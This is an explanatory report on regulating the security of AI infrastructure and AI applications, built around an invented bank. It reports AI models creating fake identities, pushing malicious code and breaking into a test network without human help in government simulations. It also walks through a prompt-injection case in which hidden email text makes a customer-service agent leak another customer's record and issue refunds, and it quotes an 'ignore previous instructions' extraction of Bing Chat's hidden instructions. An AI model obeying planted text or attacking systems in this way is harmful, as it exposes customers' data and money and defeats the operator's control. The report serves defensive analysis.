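# Securing AI Infrastructure and Securing AI Applications in Cybersecurity Regulation

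## The parts of an AI system and the kinds of rule that apply to them

Cybersecurity regulation consists of the laws, supervisory guidance and technical standards under which organisations protect their computers, data and services from attack. An organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) has both infrastructure and applications to protect. AI infrastructure is the data centres, chips, networks, cloud platforms, storage and data pipelines on which companies train and run AI models. An AI application is a service built on a model, including its instructions, connected data, tools, permissions and user interface. An attacker can break into the infrastructure much as into any other computer system, or can make the application misbehave by sending it harmful inputs. Some laws regulate the two separately and impose duties on different companies, while some supervisors deliberately examine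 them together. This difference matters most to regulated firms, which are companies such as banks and insurers that must meet cybersecurity duties set by a supervisor or a sector law.

The term "AI system" covers a model and the application and infrastructure needed to use it, though definitions differ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves AI undefined and applies "AI systems" to anything with AI capabilities, including infrastructure and whole organisations that incorporate AI. A White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, directed US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in official documents other than statutes. The new term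 covers the same technologies and does not imply superhuman ability, and existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, 2026; the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

An invented bank with operations in New York, the European Union, Britain and Singapore illustrates the parts of an AI system. For lending, the bank uses a credit model to predict whether a borrower will repay. It rents a cluster, a group of linked computers, from a cloud provider. It uses the cluster to score new loan applications and to fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training of an existing model, here on the bank's own loan records. For customer service, the bank runs an AI agent, an application that can choose and carry out actions through connected tools. The agent uses a supplier's language model and can read email,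 look up accounts and issue refunds of up to $500 without asking an employee. Fine-tuning a predictive model and running a single agent are two of the five use cases in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, a project to adapt a general catalogue of security controls to AI.

### One request, from the screen to the building

A customer in New York emails the bank to say that it has charged a $40 card fee twice. The mailbox is the user interface, and the bank's software passes the message to the agent. Before the model receives anything, the application adds two kinds of text. The first is instructions written by the bank's staff, which describe the agent's job, the refund policy and the cases that a person must handle. The second is documents that the application retrieves from the bank's records, such as the fee schedule, the customer's recent transactions and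 earlier correspondence.

All of this reaches the model as one long sequence of text. The model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which the supplier fixed in training. The model uses these weights to compute a continuation of the text, piece by piece. Here, the continuation is a structured request to use a tool, and it includes the refund function, the customer's account and the amount of $40. Ordinary software then checks that the agent has permission to make refunds and that the amount is under $500, and moves the money. The result goes back to the model, which writes a reply to the customer.

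The computation happens far from the bank. The supplier runs the model on a cloud platform, which is software that divides a provider's machines among many customers and allots them storage and network connections. The machines contain specialised chips with fast memory, which hold the model's weights and do the arithmetic. The machines are housed in a building with electric power, cooling, network lines and locked doors.

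The economics paper *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the same stack into five layers: computing power, infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services, data and data tools, models, and user-facing applications. Models have their own layer, which suggests a difficulty for any regulator who wants only two categories, infrastructure and applications. Stored model weights are a file that a thief can copy like any other. When the model runs, the same weights produce the agent's behaviour, which an outsider can influence without access to the file.

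### Who controls each part

The bank's control reaches much further down for the credit model than for the agent.

| Part | Customer-service agent | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Bank, but anyone can write to the mailbox | Bank; lending staff only |
| Instructions, permissions, refund limit | Bank | Bank; the model has no tools |
| Connected data | Bank, apart from the content of incoming email | Bank |
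| Model weights | Supplier | Bank |
| Operating systems and management software | Supplier | Bank |
| Cloud platform and chips | Supplier's cloud provider | Bank's cloud provider |
| Building | Cloud provider or its landlord | Cloud provider or its landlord |

The right-hand column follows the usual terms of rented computing. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a customer that rents basic computing infrastructure is not responsible for the machines or the physical security of the data centre, but remains responsible for operating systems, network controls, applications and data. A bank that rents a cluster is therefore responsible for any security gap it leaves in its own part.

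The division of responsibility is less settled for the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says that after a failure the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. The coalition was promoting its own framework for dividing responsibility, so it had a reason to make the current situation look bad. But the left-hand column shows how such a dispute could arise. The bank writes the instructions and grants the permissions, the supplier determines how well the model keeps to them, and a third company, with which the bank may have no contract, runs the machines.

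The same company sometimes fills several of the roles in the table. In the early 2000s, the large listed US firms that Frost and colleagues studied worked on average in two of the five layers. More recently they have averaged three to four, and some work in all five. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, lead in models but sell little computing power or cloud capacity to others. A bank that buys from an integrated firm has fewer companies to pursue after an incident, but it depends on one company for several layers.

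A part's importance does not depend on how advanced it is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), the federal supervisor of US national banks, told its examiners that a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By that reasoning, the refund tool, a few lines of ordinary code, deserves as much attention as the model that calls it.

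### Two incidents

**Incident A.** The bank's cluster has a management interface, a web page through which engineers start, stop and configure the machines. The page is part of software that the bank installed, and the bank has left it reachable from the public internet. An intruder gets in through the page, copies the credit model and the customer records that the bank had loaded for fine-tuning, and stops the cluster for nine hours, during which the bank cannot score loan applications.

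**Incident B.** A bank customer emails the agent about a fee. Below the visible question is more text, in white letters on a white background, which a human reader would miss but the model receives. The hidden text instructs the agent to open another customer's record, put the contents in its reply and refund several charges to the sender. The agent complies. It can open the record because it serves every customer and the bank has given it access to all their files. Each refund stays under $500, and the bank has set no limit on the number of refunds. Nobody has stolen a password, exploited a software flaw or broken into a server. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in text the model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator.

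### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally sort harm by which of three properties it damages, and NIST says its controls for AI aim to protect all three. Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can see information. Integrity means that information and systems stay accurate and complete, and that only those with permission can change them, and only in permitted ways. Availability means that authorised users can reach information and services when they need them.

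Incident A breaches the confidentiality of both the customer records and the credit model. The bank can replace stolen passwords but cannot recall a copied model, and whoever has the weights can run it privately and learn which loan applications it rates highly. The nine-hour stoppage is a loss of availability. There is no known loss of integrity, but an intruder who could stop the machines might also have changed training records or weights, so the bank has to compare both with clean copies before it relies on the model again.

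In Incident B, confidentiality fails as soon as the reply leaves the bank. The agent had permission to open the record but the recipient had no right to see it, so a system that checks only who opens a file would not detect the failure. Integrity is harder to judge. If it means only that data are accurate, it is intact, because no one has tampered with the database and the ledger correctly shows the refunds. But it has failed under the fuller definition, which also requires that someone with authority made the change in a permitted way. The fuller definition fits the case better, since the bank has paid out money that no one with authority had decided to pay. Availability suffers only later, if the bank switches the agent off during its investigation.

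Attacks on both infrastructure and applications can compromise confidentiality and integrity, so a regulator cannot separate the two by type of harm. The incidents differ in the route of attack and in the repair. The bank can prevent a repeat of Incident A by closing the interface and confirming that it is closed, but Incident B has no comparable fix. Megas and colleagues observe that weaknesses in AI systems tend to be harder to identify, verify and diagnose than those in other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model, its training data or the machine-learning infrastructure. The bank can limit the damage from another hidden instruction by narrowing the agent's access and capping its total refunds, but these measures do not ensure that the model will ignore the instruction.

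### Securing AI, defending with AI, and attackers who use AI

Both incidents concern the security of AI systems, which public discussion often mixes up with using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A bank can defend itself by having a model sort thousands of security alerts so that staff see the serious ones early. It must also resist attackers such as a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing fraudulent emails to its employees. NIST separates the three areas under the keywords Secure, Defend and Thwart.

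Some official documents combine different AI security issues. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs US agencies to harden government infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and work with companies to strengthen the security of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its May 2026 risk report, the OCC warned that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers on banks but acknowledged that banks can also use it to defend themselves, as Law360 reported in *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). Acting on both points would not necessarily stop a bank's own AI customer-service agent from disclosing other people's data.

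The three overlap in practice. A model that sorts security alerts is itself an AI system that an attacker may try to mislead, and the intruder in Incident A may have used AI to find the open interface. Neither changes what the bank had to protect. The dispute over separating infrastructure from applications is about securing AI.

### Rules for organisations and rules for products

An entity-based rule applies to an organisation because of what it is or does. A bank must protect its computer systems because it is a bank, and that duty covers the agent, the credit model and the rented cluster even if the rule never mentions AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on the security of financial firms' technology, is mainly entity-based. A product-based rule applies to a thing placed on the market, such as an AI system or a software product, and creates duties for those who make,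 sell or use it. The EU's AI Act is largely product-based.

Either kind of rule alone would leave part of the example bank's AI uncovered. A rule for banks does not directly bind the supplier of the agent's model, because the supplier is not a bank. The bank has to pass its duties on by contract, and a supplier with many customers may offer only its standard terms. A product-based rule can apply to the supplier, but it fits Incident A badly because the fault lay in how the bank configured its own cluster, and nobody had put that configuration on the market. The bank trains the credit model for its own use and never sells it, so a product-based rule covers the model only if the law extends to systems that a firm puts into service for itself.

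The distinction between entity-based and product-based rules does not match the distinction between infrastructure and applications. Entity-based rules for banks cover both infrastructure and applications, while those that single out data-centre operators cover only infrastructure. Network equipment and operating systems are infrastructure, but they are also products. A legislator who decides to regulate infrastructure and applications separately must therefore still decide whom to regulate and on what basis.

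### Binding rules, guidance and voluntary standards

Rules also differ in the consequences of ignoring them. Statutes and regulations are binding, and a supervisor can order a firm to comply or fine it for a breach. An authority issues supervisory guidance to explain how it interprets the binding rules or what its examiners will look at. Departing from guidance does not in itself break the law, but an examiner may take it as a sign that the firm is failing to meet a binding duty. Technical bodies publish voluntary standards, which firms adopt because they are useful or because customers expect it.

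Guidance can have even less force. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026, gives the agency's examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the framework contains no enforceable requirements and no new regulatory expectations. The OCC's wording is consistent with this, since a bank "may" document which data an agent can reach, and its controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences grow. The lawyers still recommend that banks pay attention to the framework because it shows what examiners may consider, including the security of supporting infrastructure and the breadth of an agent's permissions. After Incident B, an OCC examiner at a national bank could ask why the agent had access to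 every customer's file. To penalise the bank, however, the OCC would have to rely on a binding rule, and the framework doesn't change those rules.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, is a voluntary standard, and so is the AI profile that Megas and colleagues are building on it. The profile is unfinished. In November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed it as under review after public comments. A voluntary standard becomes binding on the supplier of the agent's model if its contract with the bank requires the supplier to follow it. A regulator can also make a standard compulsory by writing it into a regulation.

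## Attacks on the computers, data stores and data centres

Regulators writing rules for AI infrastructure have to define the term. It includes chips, storage and networks, the power and cooling of data centres, the software that manages the machines, and the pipelines that collect, clean and move data. These count only when a company uses them to train or run a model, so the same cloud data centre can be AI infrastructure for one customer but not for another.

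When it is unclear whether something belongs to the infrastructure or the application, it helps to imagine the example bank replacing one AI service with another on the same machines. The building, chips and management software would stay, but the old service's instructions, tools and permissions would go because they belong to the application.

### How AI infrastructure differs from ordinary computing

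Most of this equipment resembles any other large computer installation, so the usual security advice applies. One difference is the specialised chips, called accelerators. They can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so owners keep them busy by dividing them among many customers or departments. Training also brings data together. To fine-tune its credit model, the bank copies loan records from several systems, each with its own access rules, into one very large store that every machine in the cluster can read. Cluster-management software then spreads the job across the machines, which number in the thousands in a large cluster. Anyone who controls that software can run any program on all of them.

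Scientific supercomputers have had these features for decades. Model weights are a newer problem. Whoever copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it, and the file is small for its value. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it out in a little over two hours.

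### Break-ins through the management software

Incident A began at a management page that the bank had left open to the internet. Attackers find such pages by scanning large ranges of internet addresses. The page may not require a password, or the attacker may have one that an employee leaked. The attacker then submits a job as an engineer would, and the software runs it on machines that already have access to the data. The job can copy records or weights, search for passwords to other systems, or use the chips for the attacker's own purposes.

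In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that for about seven months attackers had been taking over clusters of computers running Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not require users to log in. Its developer, Anyscale, disputed that this was a flaw, since it expected customers to run Ray inside a protected network. Many customers had nevertheless exposed it to the internet. The attackers copied passwords and access keys and used the clusters' chips to mine cryptocurrency.

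Many servers also have a layer of management beneath the operating system, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart or reinstall the main one remotely. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a September 2026 disclosure from the security company runZero, describes critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source software for these small computers. The flaws let an attacker get past the login and gain higher privileges. runZero did not report a break-in, but this layer matters because reinstalling the server's operating system does not remove an intruder who controls the small computer.

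Access control addresses this route. The bank takes the management page off the public internet, gives each engineer a personal account with a second proof of identity, limits what each account can do and logs every job. These measures are old, but attackers still exploit systems that lack them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

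### Failures of isolation between tenants

Customers who share a machine are called tenants, and the cloud provider relies on software to keep them apart. A virtual machine gives each tenant what looks like a complete computer. Containers are lighter, but the tenants' programs share one operating system, so less separates them. An attacker can rent space like any other customer, exploit a flaw in the software that separates tenants, take control of the whole machine and read the other tenants' memory and storage. This can happen without any mistake by the victims, and their own logs may not record the attack.

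In July 2025 the chip maker Nvidia fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to its accelerators. Researchers at the security company Wiz had shown that a container with a three-line build file could take over the host machine. On shared hardware, an attacker could then have reached every other tenant's data and models. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible but does not measure losses.

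A bank can also fail to separate its own systems from each other. *AI Security in Financial Services* (Brauchler, 2026) reports that the security company NCC Group regularly finds AI workloads at financial firms that share infrastructure with other business services and keep credentials for internal applications and data stores. NCC Group sells such assessments and the note gives no figures, so it does not establish how common the problem is, but it does explain how a small breach can spread. The usual safeguard is segmentation, which divides a network into zones and lets only necessary traffic pass between them. Segmentation would not have closed the bank's open management page in Incident A, but it could have kept the intruder from reaching the payment systems. For sensitive work, the bank can also pay more to rent whole machines, so that it does not share them with other customers.

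Firms routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on them, so an intruder who controls the machine can read records and model weights from its memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk. The processor keeps the memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the cloud provider's administrators cannot read. Before a customer such as a bank releases its decryption key, the processor sends signed evidence of which software is running in the protected area, and the customer compares this with the version it approved.

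The technique still needs much work in practice. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for further work. Even with better engineering, it will protect a computation from other customers on the same hardware and from the cloud provider, but not from the mistakes of an approved program. For example, the agent in Incident B could still have sent out another customer's record if it had been running on a fully encrypted machine.

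### Compromise of a supplier

An attacker who cannot break into a well-defended cluster may be able to break into a company whose software the cluster runs. The attacker plants harmful code in the company's product, and customers install it from the supplier or a public software library. The code runs with whatever access the genuine product would have had.

The maintainers of PyTorch, a leading library for building AI models, reported that someone had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository under the name of one of PyTorch's own components. People who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 got the malicious package because the installer preferred the public copy. The package collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them to the attacker. AI can now carry out such operations too. *GPT-6 Astra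 ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into imitation open-source projects in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

Signed software is the main defence. The supplier attaches a signature that only its private key can produce, and the customer's machine refuses any package whose signature does not match. This check, or a list of exact approved versions, would have stopped the PyTorch impostor. Signing does not help if an attacker alters the software before it is signed. In 2020, intruders at SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, added code to updates that the company then signed and sent out. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. A signature shows only who released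 a program, so a bank still needs to test updates and limit what the software can reach.

Tampering is harder to detect in hardware than in software. A server can check the signature on its firmware, the software built into its components, each time it starts, but few buyers could find a change that someone had made to a chip at the factory.

### Physical damage and loss of power

The war with Iran showed in 2026 how much damage an attack on data centre buildings can do. On 1 March, objects hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) site in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, and the authorities cut the power to a cluster of data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS, the largest cloud provider, then confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a strike close to a third, in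 Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. The company's status page, quoted by Fintech News, listed structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires. Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later that month, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

The strikes clearly interrupted cloud services in the region, but their effect on banks is harder to establish. Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, attributed outages in banking and payments to the strikes. The best-documented outage was at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB). In a statement of 4 March, ADCB (2026) said that its retail mobile app and customer contact centre had been down for about 48 hours, while branches, cash machines, cards and web banking kept working. It did not give a cause. The National (2026) reported that customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates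 NBD and Emirates Islamic had also had trouble reaching digital services, but that any link between ADCB's outage and the AWS fire was unclear. The dates fit, and damage to the buildings would cause a partial failure if only some of ADCB's services ran there. A faulty update could produce the same pattern, however, so the 48-hour outage is not confirmed as an effect of the strikes.

On 15 September 2026, six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three availability zones in the Emirates. AWS divides each of its regions into these zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS had also lost its Bahrain region, where the damage reached several zones. According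 to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand. A customer there could therefore have lost all its data even after following the standard advice to spread it over several zones.

Guards, fences, fire suppression and spare generators protect a data centre against burglars, accidents and power cuts. They offer little protection against drones, and the United Arab Emirates has considered putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. For most firms, the more realistic protection is a backup in another region, far enough away that one event cannot destroy both copies. This can conflict with rules requiring banks to keep customer data in the country.

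Restoring an AI service takes more than a backup of its data. The bank could restore the credit model's weights within hours and still be unable to score a loan application, because it also needs suitable machines to run the model, a working configuration and a connection to its lending software. Other customers of the damaged region will be looking for spare accelerators at the same time. A bank that depends on the model therefore has to reserve capacity elsewhere or keep a simpler scoring method that runs on ordinary computers, and it has to rehearse the switch in either case.

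### RAND's security levels for model weights

Every backup of a model's weights is another copy that could be stolen. How much protection the copies need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

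| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates, and theft by insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable state-level attackers |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report, co-written by the security company's chief executive, that identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. The estimates depend on how many people and how much time and money an attacker has. The second category of attacker is roughly one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000, and the third is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The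 recommended measures include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them.

The levels are a non-binding scale for comparison. SL3 might be a reasonable aim for the bank's credit model, because criminals and dishonest employees have more use for the model than a foreign state does. The supplier of the agent's language model faces a different threat, because states want the weights of the most advanced models. The supplier's customers can do little to protect those weights.

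Practice has lagged behind the scale of security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become rarer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of RAND's authors, called for a US national effort to reach the top level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns that level into a first set of requirements for AI data centres. Its premise is that developers need standards that fit their work, preserve researchers' productivity and allow for updates. The experts consulted for Gekker and colleagues' paper also gave high priority to a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding the weights. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and stands to gain from parts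 of the agenda.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to attack the methods and design knowledge behind advanced models, and proposes five security levels for them, parallel to those for weights. A developer can gather weights in one place and guard them, but data centre security alone cannot protect this knowledge because it also exists in documents, messages and people's heads. An employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation.

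### The network test of December 2026

RAND's scale assumes that better attacks require more people, time and money. Recent tests of AI models put that assumption in doubt. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the results of the Institute's hardest test so far, in which OpenAI's models had to break into a simulated company network without human help.

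The network, Zero Energy, imitates that of a company doing sensitive research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier tests the institute had planted a weak route for the models to find, but this time it planted none. It gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

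GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier simulated networks. The notable result in April was that Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route.

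Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it gave them no login credentials. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one built-in Windows protection was off and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. However, the lack of internet access and the small network, which offered fewer ways in, may have held the models back. The institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its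 Own?* (2026).

Zero Energy contained no accelerators, cluster or cloud platform, so the test did not measure the security of AI infrastructure directly. The result is still relevant because engineers commonly manage clusters from a company network, and an intruder who takes over an administrator's account there gets the administrator's access. It suggests that careful design and expert review do not stop an attacker of this ability who already has a foothold. Whether a good security team would have caught the models in time remains untested. The team would have had less than fifteen and a half hours to stop a median run, which could start on a Friday evening and finish the next morning.

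This makes slowing an intruder down more valuable. If the supplier of a one-terabyte model limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to send the file out. Text answers to customers are tiny by comparison, but a busy service would need a higher limit, which would let a thief copy the weights faster. The weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra also deserve more protection than before the test, because OpenAI can vet and monitor its users but not a thief running a private copy.

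The cost of an attack also affects the choice of security level. This attack cost $168, far below the $10,000 limit RAND sets for a lone professional, its second category of attacker, but the work was more skilled than that category suggests. The comparison is rough, because the $168 covers only model use, and the models started with a foothold. Even so, a firm that chose its security level in 2024 based on which attackers could afford to target it should reassess that choice.

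NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addressed all organisations. The agency's practical advice was to expose less to the internet and install security updates faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That advice also applies to the attacks that firms already face. A week earlier, the NCSC had reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). A bank that has left a management page open is at greater risk from these routine attacks than from new weaknesses found by the best models.

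### Weights, training data and document stores

Model weights, training data and the documents that an application retrieves are all stored on infrastructure, so an intruder who breaks into the storage can reach any of them. But they fail the check of whether something would stay in place if the same machines ran a different service. If the bank replaced the agent with the credit model, it would also replace the weights and the documents. Changing any of the three changes what the application does.

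Weights come closest to being infrastructure. The bank rarely changes them after training, so it can record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the file does, and check the file against it before each use. Copying or tampering with the weights usually requires a break-in, but the effects of tampering appear in the application. An intruder who altered the credit model's weights could make it approve loans for people with a certain combination of details, while the machines ran normally and the lending staff saw nothing unusual.

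Training data are harder to classify, because an attacker can corrupt them without breaking into anything. Suppose a fraud ring takes out hundreds of small loans and repays them promptly. The bank later adds these records to its training data, and the credit model learns to rate applicants who resemble the ring's members as low risk. Access control and fingerprints cannot detect the problem, because the storage is secure and every record is accurate. The bank has to look for odd patterns in the data and test the model after training. If it finds the cause late, it may have to remove the records and train the model again.

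The agent's document store holds the fee schedule and earlier correspondence, and a change there takes effect at the next request, without any training. An intruder could edit the fee schedule so that the agent refunds valid charges. If the bank files incoming email in the same store, a customer could insert a prompt injection by writing to the bank. In either case, the refund software would receive an ordinary request. Brauchler warns that when a model receives poisoned data, the systems behind it may act on its decision as if it were valid.

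The most workable classification separates the storage from its contents. The storage is infrastructure, and whoever runs it should prevent unauthorised copying and changes. The contents are also part of the application, and whoever runs the application should check where they came from and how they affect its behaviour. Without this second duty, the agent could keep making payments based on a false fee schedule while a cloud provider truthfully reported that nobody had broken in and the bank's software team truthfully reported that nobody had changed the code. A law that assigns infrastructure and applications to different companies or supervisors must specify who is responsible for the contents.

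## Attacks through the AI application

An AI application is the whole service that a company builds on a model, including its instructions, data, tools, permissions and interface. If the bank rewrites the instructions or adds a tool, the service changes even though the model's weights stay the same, so testing the model alone cannot show whether the application is safe. The example bank has two AI applications. One is the agent, and the other is the credit model together with the screen where lending staff enter an applicant's details and read a score.

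An application can fail even when every server it runs on is secure. Servers check who is making a request and whether that account has permission, but not whether the request makes sense. This gap rarely matters in ordinary software, because programmers decide in advance which requests it can make and when. An AI agent's model instead writes each request based on the text it has received, including text from untrusted sources.

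### The comparison with SQL injection

Many security specialists first understood prompt injection through an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the bank's website looks up an account by adding whatever a visitor types to the end of the command "show the account numbered". If a visitor types "7, or any other account", the database treats the extra words as part of the command and returns every account. Parameterised queries fix this completely. The website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, and the database uses that text only to fill the blank. It then searches for an account numbered "7, or any other account" and finds none.

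The NCSC once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). The attacks are similar, since in both someone supplies data that the system acts on as an instruction, but they can't be fixed in the same way. A database handles commands and values differently, so programmers can keep them apart, whereas a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. The bank can label a passage as customer email, but the label is only more text. Developers can also train a model to put the operator's instructions first, which makes it less likely to obey the attacker but doesn't rule it out.

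David C prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". On this view, organisations have to manage a risk that no safeguard fully removes, and should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate that risk. The ordinary code around the model could still provide a dependable boundary, and David C recommends putting most of the design effort there.

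### Incident B step by step

In Incident B, every component except the model did what its programmers intended.

| Step | What happens | Why no check stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mail server accepts the customer's email | The sender is genuine and the email has no malicious attachment |
| 2 | The application retrieves the text and places it after the bank's instructions | Plain text has no colours, so the white words look like the others |
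| 3 | The model treats the hidden passage as an instruction and requests another customer's record | Nothing dependably marks the passage as data |
| 4 | The records system opens the file | The agent has permission to open every customer's file |
| 5 | The model requests several refunds to the sender | Each is under $500, and the bank has not limited their number |
| 6 | The application sends a reply containing the other customer's details | The agent has permission to answer email |

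Better encryption, faster security updates or a stronger login for engineers would not change any row of this table. The attacker did not need to write the instruction in white, because no employee reads the email before the agent does. The white lettering only delays discovery if someone looks at the mailbox later.

The sender in Incident B wrote to the agent directly, but an attacker does not need to be a customer or have any contact with the bank's systems. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV instructing a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside material that the system is processing for someone else. If the bank's agent read web pages or supplier invoices, anyone who could edit those could attack it in the same way.

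### Extraction, poisoned data and excessive permissions

An attacker can also extract confidential information through an application's normal interface. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and reveal the text above his message. The chatbot revealed its hidden instructions. A similar request to the bank's agent could reveal the $500 limit and the names of its tools, which would help someone plan Incident B. The bank should write the agent's instructions assuming outsiders will read them, and keep passwords out of them.

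Attackers can also extract information from the credit model through queries, even though it has no conversation to manipulate. A dishonest loan broker could submit hundreds of applications, changing one detail each time, to work out which details turn a refusal into an approval. The intruder in Incident A learned the same thing by copying the weights. The broker's method takes longer but requires no break-in, and each application looks legitimate on its own. Limiting the number of applications slows the broker down, and monitoring for near-identical ones may expose the pattern.

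Poisoned data works by being false, so it doesn't need to contain an instruction. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* distinguishes poisoning a model during training, which an intruder can also do by tampering with stored data, from hijacking an agent in use. Some cases fall in between. For example, a bank's agent might save a short note after each conversation. A customer writes that a branch manager has agreed to waive all his fees, and the agent records this as a fact. A month later it retrieves the note and pays a refund. A filter for hidden instructions would miss this attack because the note contains none. The bank has to record where each note came from and prevent the agent from treating a customer's claim as the bank's decision. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, treats indirect injection as dangerous mainly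 because it can persist and spread at scale, more than because any single attempt succeeds. A planted passage can take effect each time an agent reads it.

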